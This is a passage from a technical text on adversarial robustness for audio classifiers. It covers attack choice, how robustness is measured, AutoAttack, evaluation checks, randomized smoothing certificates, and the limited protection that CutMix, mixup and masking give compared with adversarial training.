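| APGD, two steps | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |

The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Training with APGD instead of PGD raised accuracy by 1.1 points against the kind of perturbation used in training, but lowered it by 1.8 points on clean images and by 1.0 to 1.6 points against the other two kinds. The 1.1-point gain amounts to 55 of the 5,000 test images, and each attack appears to have had only one training run. A slightly larger budget or a higher TRADES weight would produce roughly the same pattern, and APGD's large steps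 do tend to make its perturbations larger. Showing that APGD is better, and not just stronger, would require comparing the APGD-trained network with a PGD-trained network that has the same clean accuracy.

With ten steps, as Jati and colleagues used, APGD would have checkpoints after steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, enough for its step size to adapt. Its advantage could be larger with ten steps than with fewer, but even in long tests it averaged less than one point over well-tuned PGD. On present evidence, the choice between APGD and PGD matters much less for an audio developer than using several steps of either. In the speaker recognition study, training with ten steps instead of one raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 0% to 43%.

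## How robustness is measured

Jati and colleagues' best speaker recognition network correctly identified the speaker in 43% of clips under a 100-step attack. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 43% under the worst perturbations within the same budget, because no practical attack is certain to find them.

### Three measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test recordings that a network f classifies correctly under every perturbation within a budget ε. A different measure asks how small a perturbation can be and still fool the network on a given recording:

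$$r(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

Papers usually report the mean or median of r(x) over the test set. Certified accuracy at a radius R is the share of recordings that the network provably labels correctly under every perturbation with a norm below R.

A recording x counts towards robust accuracy at ε exactly when r(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network wrong, is larger than ε. The full list of these sizes therefore gives the robust accuracy at every budget, but their average loses most of that information. Suppose two networks are each tested on five clips, with r(x) = 0 when the network is wrong without any attack.

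| | Smallest successful perturbations | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ε = 1 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 1.5, 3 | 40% | 40% | 0.4 | 1.02 |
| Network B | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 80% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.48 |

B is better at the smaller budget and by the median, but A is better at the larger budget and by the mean. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends plotting accuracy against the budget, which avoids having to choose a single budget or summary statistic.

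Some papers report robustness relative to clean performance, as Heinrich and colleagues do for bird classifiers. These papers should also report the clean figure, because a network can have a higher relative score and still be less accurate under attack. A network whose accuracy drops from 40% to 36% under attack keeps nine-tenths of it, while one that drops from 90% to 72% keeps eight-tenths but is right twice as often.

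### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack fools the network on a recording, that recording is not robust. If the attack fails, either no such perturbation exists or the attack missed it. Accuracy under attack can therefore only be too high, and the smallest perturbation an attack finds can only be too large. For any one classifier:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

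Gradient masking can make a network appear far more robust than it is, because the network's gradients do not lead an attacker to damaging perturbations that exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

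Masking can happen by accident. Suppose a network's score for "siren" is 120 higher than its score for any other class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights the other classes by their probabilities, here about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for a 32-bit number. The computer rounds these probabilities to zero, so the gradient is zero for every sample and PGD never moves from its starting point. Dividing all the scores by ten would leave every label unchanged and give the same attack a usable gradient. Croce and Hein found an image network with this problem that kept 79.7% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only about 40% under other attacks.

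A non-differentiable step in the input processing, such as an MP3 encoder, has a similar effect. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the step normally when computing the loss, but treating it as if it returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient. They call the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the step is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

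BPDA works only if the step returns something close to its input. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, placed audio codecs in front of a speaker recognition system. With BPDA, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack succeeded against variable-bit-rate AAC and MP3 with perturbations at most 4 dB louder than those of an attack that ignored the codec. Against the constant-bit-rate versions, the perturbations had to be 18 to 20 dB louder. Chen and colleagues found that constant-bit-rate coding changes the sound more, which makes the approximation poor, and they leave better approximations to future work. The apparent robustness of constant-bit-rate coding may therefore come from a weak attack.

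An ordinary log-mel spectrogram is differentiable, so developers have no reason to use approximate gradients. The more common fault in audio papers is running attacks for too few steps. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any real attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so a limit on steps is not a sensible part of the budget.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a standard test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks on each input:

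1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, aimed at nine classes in the same way.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries.

Each run of the gradient attacks has 100 steps. An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks.

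The loss in the second attack deals with the problem of very large scores. In its basic form, with z for the scores and π for their order from highest to lowest, it is:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

If the correct class has a score of 9 and the next two have 6 and 3, the loss is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3), or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 40 leaves the loss at −0.5, so confident scores no longer make the gradient vanish.

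Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 image networks from published defences. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The next table shows four of the CIFAR10 networks.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
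| TRADES | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

Both adversarially trained networks lost only about three points. The results for the other two show why testing with one attack is not enough. APGD with the cross-entropy loss almost completely missed the weakness of Pang and colleagues' network. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB fooled no additional images, and the strongest attack was the one that used no gradients. A developer who trains with APGD and then tests only with APGD also risks missing a weakness, and the risk is greater because the network was trained against that attack.

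Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 image defences by 2022, lists each defence's best known accuracy separately from its AutoAttack result (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) goes further: it studies the source code of thirteen defences for weak points and designs a separate attack for each.

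Using AutoAttack on sound takes some adjustment:

- It assumes inputs between 0 and 1. A waveform between -1 and 1 must be shifted and halved first, which also halves ε.
- If the budget is a minimum SNR, each clip needs its own ε.
- The targeted DLR loss uses the four highest scores, so it cannot test a detector with two classes, such as real and fake voices.
- Nine target classes cover every possible error on UrbanSound8K but only nine of the 49 on ESC-50.
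- Square Attack changes square patches of a picture, and somebody has to decide what should replace them in a waveform.

### Checks for an audio evaluation

Most of the checklist by Carlini and colleagues carries over to audio directly. A sound evaluation would do at least the following:

- Attack the whole chain from the waveform to the class scores, including any codec or noise reduction.
- Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and try about ten random starting points.
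- Run the same attack on an ordinarily trained network, where it should succeed almost every time.
- Include an attack without gradients, and random noise at the same SNR. If either fools the network on clips that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is too weak.
- Combine the attacks clip by clip, counting a clip as robust only if it survives all of them.
- Raise the budget until accuracy collapses.

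An SNR of 0 dB is a convenient setting for checking an audio attack. At this level, the attacker can silence every clip, and the network must give all the silent clips the same label. ESC-50 has 50 classes of equal size, so true accuracy under attack cannot exceed 2%. A higher measured accuracy means that the attack isn't working.

Chen and colleagues' results for a speaker recognition network show how to read such checks. They trained it with ten-step PGD.

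| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| FGSM | 19.6% | 75.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0% | 58.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 53.8% |
| FAKEBOB (black-box) | 0.35% | 85.6% |
| SirenAttack (black-box) | 0.38% | 86.7% |
| Kenansville (signal processing) | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2, no limit | 0% at 55.9 dB | 0% at 37.0 dB |

PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, FAKEBOB and SirenAttack, as expected if the gradients are useful. Increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowers accuracy by another four points, so a run of 1,000 steps would be worth doing. Kenansville distorts the recordings more than the other attacks do, so its result is less alarming than it would be at the same budget. The result more likely shows that the training did not cover the perturbations this attack uses than that it masked the gradients.

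In the last row, accuracy is zero in both columns because the attack has no limit, so only the SNR is informative. It fell by 19 dB, which means the attacker needed perturbations about nine times larger.

*Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020) argues that its defence does not mask gradients because PGD is more effective than FGSM, white-box attacks are more effective than black-box ones, and accuracy approaches zero at large perturbation budgets. These results are reassuring, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to treating such checks as a sufficient test, because some networks that mask gradients pass them.

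*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct check of attack strength. It turns the classifier into a two-class problem in which an adversarial example always exists within the budget. An attack that cannot find one is too weak, so its failure on the original problem is little evidence of robustness. The test should work for audio too, since it does not depend on the input being an image.

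### Reading an early audio study

The methods in Alfonso Sallo and colleagues' 2020 study of environmental sounds are now mainly of historical interest. They trained six networks designed for images on four kinds of spectrogram from ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K. For adversarial training, they used only FGSM examples, with no clean ones. They tested the networks with five white-box attacks and one black-box attack. All except DeepFool targeted a randomly chosen wrong label.

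Within an ℓ2 budget of 3 on the spectrogram, the fooling scores of the adversarially trained networks ranged from 49% to 59%. Without a limit on perturbation size, the scores exceeded 90% for every network. To exceed 90%, the attacks needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times larger than before adversarial training.

The size ratio is the best evidence in the study. It was above 1 in all 48 combinations of network, spectrogram and dataset, so the training made these attacks harder. The success of the unlimited attacks rules out the crudest kind of gradient masking. But the gain is small compared with the ninefold increase that Chen and colleagues found with PGD training. The use of FGSM may explain the smaller gain, although the two studies also differ in task, network and input.

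The scores of 49% to 59% are much harder to interpret. It would be wrong to conclude that the networks resisted attack on 41% to 51% of recordings, for several reasons:

- Each score is an average over the six attacks. If every attack fooled a network on 54% of clips, together they could have fooled it on anything from 54% to 100%.
- Reaching a randomly chosen label is harder than causing any error. Untargeted versions of the same attacks would probably have scored higher.
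- The score is the area under a curve of attack success, which is not quite the same thing as a share of recordings.
- The attacked recordings came from the entire datasets, so they probably included training examples, on which adversarially trained networks tend to do better.

The budget is also hard to interpret. A 1,568 by 768 spectrogram has about 1.2 million entries, so a perturbation with a norm of 3, spread evenly, changes each entry by 0.0027. Readers can't convert this to a signal-to-noise ratio without knowing the scale of the entries. The attacked spectrograms also may not correspond to any sound.

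The study also shows that the choice of measure can change the ranking. AlexNet, the oldest design, had the lowest fooling score in all eight combinations of spectrogram and dataset, but it never ranked first by the size ratio. ResNet-56 ranked first by that ratio in four combinations. The ratio compares each network with its own ordinary version, so the smallest perturbation that fools a fragile network can double in size and the network can still be easier to fool than a sturdier one that gained less.

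### Randomized smoothing

A certificate removes the guesswork about attacks, but for large networks it requires a change to the classifier. Randomized smoothing turns a base network f into a smoothed classifier g. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, and returns the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the top label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change g's label:

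$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.01, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.0128, and 0.99 gives 0.0233.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the recording, and a perturbation shifts the whole cloud. The worst case is a flat boundary between classes, at right angles to the shift. If a share p of the cloud is on the correct side, the centre is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, the share on the correct side is:

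$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half until ‖δ‖ reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other boundary with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the network.

Nobody knows p exactly in practice, so the developer classifies n noisy copies and computes a lower confidence bound on p, accepting a small chance α that the certificate is wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each large photograph. They certified 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) extends the method to transcripts by certifying that the error rate stays below a threshold.

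The certificate covers g, not f, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an adversarially trained network used without the added noise.

### What the audio certificates cover

In June 2026, Park and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to Speech Commands (one-second clips, 12 classes) and ESC-50. They used 10,000 noisy copies per clip and α = 0.001. Their certified accuracy is the share of clips classified correctly with a certified radius above zero.

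| Dataset | σ | Certified accuracy | Median radius | Median SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | 0.0025 | 92.3% | 0.007996 | 83.98 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.0025 | 68.7% | 0.007996 | 90.97 dB |
| Speech Commands | 0.02 | 92.1% | 0.063972 | 65.92 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.02 | 65.5% | 0.063972 | 72.91 dB |

Park and colleagues use the first two rows to argue, correctly, that a radius means little without the energy of the recording. The 7 dB difference comes entirely from clip length, because at the same RMS, a clip five times longer has a norm √5 times larger (6.99 dB).

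The identical radii are not a coincidence either. If f gives the same label to all n noisy copies, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), and no better result is possible. For 10,000 copies:

$$0.001^{1/10{,}000}\approx 0.99931,\qquad \Phi^{-1}(0.99931)\approx 3.1986,\qquad 3.1986\times 0.0025\approx 0.007996$$

This is the median radius for both datasets, and the medians at the other noise levels are also 3.1986σ. The typical clip therefore reached the highest radius that 10,000 copies can certify. The medians depend on σ and the number of copies, so they do not show how the two networks differ. Using 100,000 copies would raise the limit only to about 3.81σ, a gain of 1.5 dB.

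More noise would help much more. Raising σ eightfold hardly lowered certified accuracy, so the experiments stopped well before noise seriously impaired the networks. Even the largest certified radius is small for audio. At 66 dB, the certificate for a typical spoken word covers perturbations up to about a third as large as those that fooled Chen and colleagues' ordinary speaker network.

By the same arithmetic, larger certificates would be hard to obtain. With 10,000 copies, a certified perturbation is at least 32 dB quieter than the added noise for a one-second clip, and 39 dB quieter for a five-second clip. To certify 40 dB, the network would have to label nearly every noisy copy correctly at an SNR of 8 dB for the short clip and 1 dB for the long one. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise because they contain more detail to average over. In a five-second clip,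 a siren that lasts throughout might benefit in the same way, but a half-second bark would not.

In Park and colleagues' tests, clipping enlarged the change reaching the network by a factor of 231 to 272. Nearly all of this change must have come from clipping the recording's peaks, not from amplifying the noise. The noise had an RMS of only 0.0025, while the change had an RMS of about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 1 for the recording. With twice the noise, the factor would be about half as large.

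The theorem still holds after clipping, but it applies to a classifier that includes the clipping step. Certified accuracy fell from 92% to 80% on Speech Commands and from 69% to 54% on ESC-50.

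## CutMix, mixup and masking applied to sound

The developer can alter the batch of recordings drawn in step 1 of the training loop before any attack. Mixup, CutMix and masking do this at random, without using the network's loss, and add almost no computation. Audio developers use them mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary recordings, but several image papers report that they also make networks more robust.

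### Mixing, cutting, blanking and splicing

Mixup, introduced by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, is a weighted sum of two training examples and of their labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_A+(1-\lambda)x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

Here y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weight λ is a random number from a Beta(α, α) distribution. All values between 0 and 1 are equally likely if α = 1, while a small α usually puts λ near 0 or 1, so one example makes up most of the mix.

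CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, replaces a piece of one example with the piece at the same position in another:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B$$

The mask M is 1 where x_A stays and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The label formula is the same as for mixup, but λ is now the fraction of x_A that remains.

When CutMix is applied to a waveform, the pasted piece is a stretch of time. Pasting one second of siren over part of a four-second clip of barking replaces 16,000 of its 64,000 samples, so the label becomes 0.75 dog bark and 0.25 siren. The cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the network outputs these probabilities. A network that assigns 0.93 to dog bark and 0.05 to siren has a loss of 0.80, so CutMix discourages confident answers on mixed clips.

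In a spectrogram, the piece is a rectangle. Yun and colleagues make its width and height √(1 − λ) times those of the image. For λ = 0.75, the rectangle covers 200 of the 400 columns and 64 of the 128 bands, a quarter of the spectrogram. The label weights are again 0.75 and 0.25, but the clip now contains half of the siren's bands for two seconds instead of all of them for one.

*SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019), designed for speech recognition, blanks parts of a log-mel spectrogram and keeps the label. A time mask covers a random stretch of up to T columns, and a frequency mask covers up to F adjacent bands. One setting is T = 100 (one second) and F = 27 out of 80 bands. A time mask that long could blank the whole word in a Speech Commands clip, so a further setting caps the share of the clip that a mask can cover. SpecAugment also warps the time axis slightly, but this has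 little effect. Removing the warping raised the word error rate on the harder test recordings from 10.0% to 10.1%, while removing either kind of mask raised it to about 11%.

Masking methods differ in the value they use to fill the masked region. SpecAugment uses the spectrogram's mean value. *Comparison of semi-supervised deep learning algorithms for audio classification* (2021), which uses UrbanSound8K, fills a rectangle with −80 dB, the level of silence in its spectrograms.

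*SPLICEOUT* (Jain, Mittal and colleagues, 2021) deletes random stretches of audio and joins what remains, which shortens the clip. Combined with mixup and frequency masks, this gave 86.7% accuracy on UrbanSound8K, compared with 86.4% for time masks in the same combination. The main benefit is speed, since shorter inputs take less computation.

| Method | Effect on four seconds of barking | Label |
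|---|---|---|
| Mixup, λ = 0.75 | An equally loud siren joins in throughout, at a third of the barking's amplitude | 0.75 bark, 0.25 siren |
| CutMix, λ = 0.75 | A siren replaces one second | 0.75 bark, 0.25 siren |
| SpecAugment, time mask | One second goes blank | Bark |
| SpliceOut | One second disappears, leaving three | Bark |

### Sounds add up, but they do not cover each other

Sound waves add in the air, so mixup on waveforms gives a recording that a microphone could have made. Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Learning from Between-class Examples for Deep Sound Recognition*, use this to justify a very similar method. People can hear both sounds in a mixture and tell which is louder, but a network trained in the ordinary way labelled some mixtures of barking and rain as a crying baby. Training on mixtures discourages such errors.

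The physical argument does not apply to log-mel spectrograms. If a band is at 0 dB in the siren and −40 dB in the barking, adding the waveforms at half amplitude gives about −6 dB, but averaging the log spectrograms gives −20 dB. Mixing spectrograms can still help. In the mixup paper, it reduced the error of the larger of two Speech Commands networks from 4.6% to 3.4%, though it increased the smaller network's error.

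CutMix is less natural for sound than for photographs. In a photograph, a nearby object hides whatever is behind it, so a pasted patch looks somewhat like a real scene. Simultaneous sounds add together instead, so a recording of a siren and a barking dog contains both. Joining two waveforms also tends to produce a click, which a network could learn to associate with a mixed label. A crossfade of a few milliseconds would remove most of the click.

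Cutting rectangles from a spectrogram causes a further problem because frequency bands are not interchangeable. With 128 mel bands up to 8 kHz, the lower 64 reach only about 1.8 kHz. If a siren sweeps between 600 and 1,200 Hz, a box over the upper bands contains only its overtones, but the label still gives the siren a weight of 0.25. *MMViT* (2023) avoids this by cutting only along the time axis.

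CutMix, as Yun and colleagues define it, keeps each patch at its original frequencies because the box has the same position in both examples, although Kim, Han and Ko (2021) object in *SpecMix* that it moves patches to different ones. SpecMix swaps whole frequency bands and whole stretches of time, so it makes no isolated rectangles. On recordings of city scenes, it raised one network's accuracy from 59.6% to 62.1%, while CutMix gave 59.5%. With a better network, the two methods were closer, at 71.6% for SpecMix and 70.9% for CutMix, compared with 68.9% for neither.

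### When the mixed label is wrong

CutMix sets the label by counting samples or spectrogram cells, but a sound may occupy very few of them. If a four-second clip is silent except for a half-second bark in the middle, a random one-second excerpt misses the bark half of the time. When a developer pastes such an excerpt into a four-second siren recording, the label still includes 0.25 bark. SpecAugment could produce almost the same input, a siren with a silent gap, and label it entirely as siren. A developer who uses both methods may therefore train the network towards different labels for nearly identical inputs.

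Pasting a random second of siren into the bark clip is worse, because one time in six it covers the whole bark. The clip then contains only a siren surrounded by silence, but its label is 0.75 bark.

A similar problem occurs with speech. Speech Commands includes both "forward" and "four". Replacing the second half of "forward" leaves something very close to "four", but the label gives "four" no weight.

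Such clips are common. Tokozume and colleagues trimmed completely silent sections from the ends of ESC-50 recordings before mixing them. In bird recordings, the label may be wrong even before mixing. In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tried training on random five-second windows from longer recordings, accepting that the labelled species might be silent in some of them. *MetaPerch* (2026) gives every window all the labels of its recording, because the annotations do not include times.

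In mixup, the equivalent problem is loudness. If the siren has ten times the amplitude of the barking, a mixture of 0.2 siren and 0.8 barking still has a siren 2.5 times stronger than the barking. Tokozume and colleagues correct for this by changing the weight of the first sound from r, the value in the label, to

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(G_1-G_2)/20}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

where G₁ and G₂ are the levels of the two sounds in decibels. In the example p is 1/41, which brings the amplitudes to the intended ratio of 1 to 4. They take each level from the loudest tenth of a second or so, so the silence around a bark does not count against it. For one network on ESC-50, mixing without the correction reduced the error from 29.2% to 26.8%, and mixing with it reduced the error to 24.1%.

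A developer could adapt this to CutMix by weighting each label by the energy that remains from its recording. Pasted silence and a bark that the cut removes would then both get a weight of zero. But this would fail for a faint bird in loud wind, because nearly all the energy belongs to the wind. Labels with times allow a better solution. *Semi-supervised Sound Event Detection with Local and Global Consistency Regularization* (2023) cuts a network's frame-by-frame predictions in the same places as the sound, so each moment keeps its own label.

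Proportional labels may not be right for overlapping sounds. A faint bird is as present as a loud one, so van Merriënboer and colleagues give every species in a mixture the same target, whatever its loudness. But on ESC-50, where each clip has one label, Tokozume and colleagues got their lowest error (24.1%) with proportional labels. Counting both sounds as fully present gave 25.0%, and using only the label of the dominant sound gave 26.5%.

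CutMix still improves clean accuracy when the label weights don't match the proportions of the mixed inputs, but by less. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, CutMix with proportional labels reduced the error from 16.5% to 14.5%. When Yun and colleagues gave each class a weight of one half regardless of patch size, the error was 15.2%.

### Robustness to one-step attacks

Yun and colleagues also reported that CutMix made networks much more robust. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy under FGSM was 8.2% after ordinary training and 31.0% after training with CutMix. Training on images with a square blanked out and nothing pasted in gave 11.5%. They did not repeat the test with a multi-step attack.

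The mixup paper shows how much this can matter by testing both kinds of attack with the same budget of 4/255. Two other image studies used FGSM. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) compares ordinary mixup with a version that mixes a network's internal representations. *RandoMix* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) chooses at random between mixup, CutMix and two other cutting methods. The table gives accuracy under attack.

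| Study and images | Attack | Ordinary training | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, ImageNet | FGSM | 8.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet | FGSM | 9.3% | 24.8% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet | Ten-step FGSM | 0.1% | 0.4% | – |
| *Manifold Mixup*, CIFAR10 | FGSM | 36.3% | 71.5% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 15.4% | 35.6% | 15.3% |

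Mixup's gain on ImageNet disappears under the ten-step attack. Almost every photograph therefore had damaging perturbations within the budget, and FGSM missed many of them. Mixup's top-five accuracy under ten steps was slightly lower than ordinary training's (4.2% against 6.6%). The FGSM results in the first two rows are close, so CutMix's 31.0% would probably collapse in the same way.

*Manifold Mixup* reports the same pattern for its method, which helped against FGSM but not significantly against PGD. The paper also mentions gradient masking as a difficulty in such tests.

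In the *RandoMix* experiments, CutMix did not help even against FGSM. The images and network differed from those of Yun and colleagues, so the results do not contradict each other, but the original gain clearly does not hold in general. Random mixing of all four methods reached 36.2%, hardly better than mixup alone, and fell as low as 24.2% when mixup was chosen less often.

*RandoMix* also includes experiments on Speech Commands, but they measure only clean accuracy, which was 98.25% with ordinary training, 98.36% with CutMix, 98.59% with mixup and 98.77% with the random combination. The audio networks were not attacked, so these results are not evidence of robustness in audio.

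*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) also makes a theoretical case for mixup, relating it to a second-order approximation of the adversarial loss, which treats the loss around each example as a quadratic curve. The approximation worked well on a toy set of two-dimensional points, but a deep network's loss can bend much more sharply within the perturbation budget. The paper's attack on real images (1,000 photographs of house numbers) was again FGSM.

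### Augmentation alone against PGD

Most papers that credit mixup or CutMix with robustness also used flipped, rotated or recoloured training images. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger et al., 2024) separated the effects of these classical augmentations from those of five newer methods. The study trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the newer methods, both alone and combined with the classical ones. It varied the share of altered images from 10% to 100% and attacked every network with PGD.

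Mixup and CutMix, when used alone, made the networks clearly less robust than no augmentation did, and robustness fell further as the share of altered images grew. CutMix still improved clean accuracy, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness. The classical methods improved both clean accuracy and robustness.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that the newer methods improve robustness only in combination with classical ones. In their results, however, classical augmentation with CutMix improved robustness less than classical augmentation alone, so the gain seems to have come from the classical methods.

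None of these networks was secure. Even the best were wrong on roughly half of the images or more under an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR10. The study also covers only images, as the paper acknowledges. It lists time and frequency masks among the classical methods for audio but does not test them.

### Random changes and an optimising attacker

A rough calculation shows why CutMix gives so little protection. If two recordings are equally loud and unrelated, replacing a share s of one with the other creates a perturbation with an SNR of −10 log₁₀(2s) dB. Replacing one second of a four-second recording gives an SNR of 3 dB. To keep it at 40 dB or above, the pasted piece could be at most three samples long. If λ is uniform, only about one CutMix example in 20,000 is that close to its original recording, compared with about one in 140 for mixup with α = 1.

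Nearly all the training examples therefore lie far outside the attacker's budget. They train the network to change its output between one recording and another, but hardly constrain its output near the original. The few examples inside the budget are shifted towards other recordings, while the attacker searches for whichever direction raises the loss most.

Adding more random examples close to the recording would not solve this. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also measured how often random perturbations of a fixed size changed a network's label. On CIFAR10, this happened about 1% of the time or less, even in networks that PGD fooled on at least half of the images. A network can already be right almost everywhere around an example and still fail at the points an attacker finds.

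Random augmentation helps against attackers who cannot optimise against the network itself. In the mixup paper, which tested perturbations computed with ten-step FGSM on a separate ImageNet network, accuracy was 42.7% for a network trained without mixup and 59.1% for one trained with it. The test provides little evidence of robustness to attackers who estimate gradients by querying the network repeatedly.

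The audio evidence is mixed, and little of it concerns CutMix. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four designs of speech recogniser without augmentation, with speed changes, and with speed changes plus background noise and reverberation. The recognisers trained with noise and reverberation were more robust to adversarial attacks. By contrast, the speaker recognition network that Jati and colleagues trained with white noise had 0% accuracy under PGD. Both results can be right, since noise may force the attacker to use a larger perturbation without protecting any recording at a given budget. The results may also differ because real background noise and echoes are more varied than white noise.

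A deepfake voice detector trained with RandAugment did worse than guessing under a five-step waveform attack. The PaSST and CNN14 networks were trained with both masking and mixing but still failed under filter attacks.

Testing CutMix directly on sound would take little compute. A developer could train two UrbanSound8K networks, one with CutMix and one without, and attack both with 100-step PGD at SNRs from 70 dB down to 20 dB. Both would probably score close to zero at 20 dB, so the useful result would be the SNR at which each network starts to fail.

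## CutMix combined with adversarial training

CutMix on its own gives almost no protection against a multi-step attack. On CIFAR10, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *AugRmixAT*, measured 1.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD for a network trained with CutMix and 0.8% for one trained without it. Adversarial training supplies the worst-case perturbations that CutMix lacks. The argument for adding CutMix to it runs as follows:

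1. Adversarial training overfits. Late in training, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training examples but falls on new ones.
2. More varied training data delays or prevents this fall.
3. CutMix adds variety, because it can join any two examples at any position, and it leaves the fine detail inside each piece intact.
4. CutMix should therefore raise robust accuracy.

Evidence from images strongly supports the first two premises, but they are not enough to establish the conclusion. A developer can avoid the late drop in accuracy by stopping training early, so CutMix is only useful if it also raises the highest accuracy that training reaches.

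### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, gave the name "robust overfitting" to the fall described in the first premise. Developers usually continue ordinary training for as long as they can because accuracy on new examples rarely suffers, but in adversarial training it suffers badly. The next table gives robust accuracy on test images at the best point of training and at the end.

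| Images | Budget | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

On CIFAR10, accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Smoother schedules made the later decline more gradual but did not remove it, and their peak accuracy was lower. Larger networks were more robust overall but also overfitted. This overfitting differs from the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training.

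The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer holds back some training examples, attacks them after each pass, and keeps the parameters that performed best on them. Holding back 1,000 CIFAR10 images was enough to get within 0.2 points of the best accuracy on the test set.

Early stopping also explains much of the apparent advantage of TRADES. The published TRADES network, with 56.6% robust accuracy, came from an early point in training. When Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary PGD training early, with the same network design and 20-step attack, they got 57.7%.

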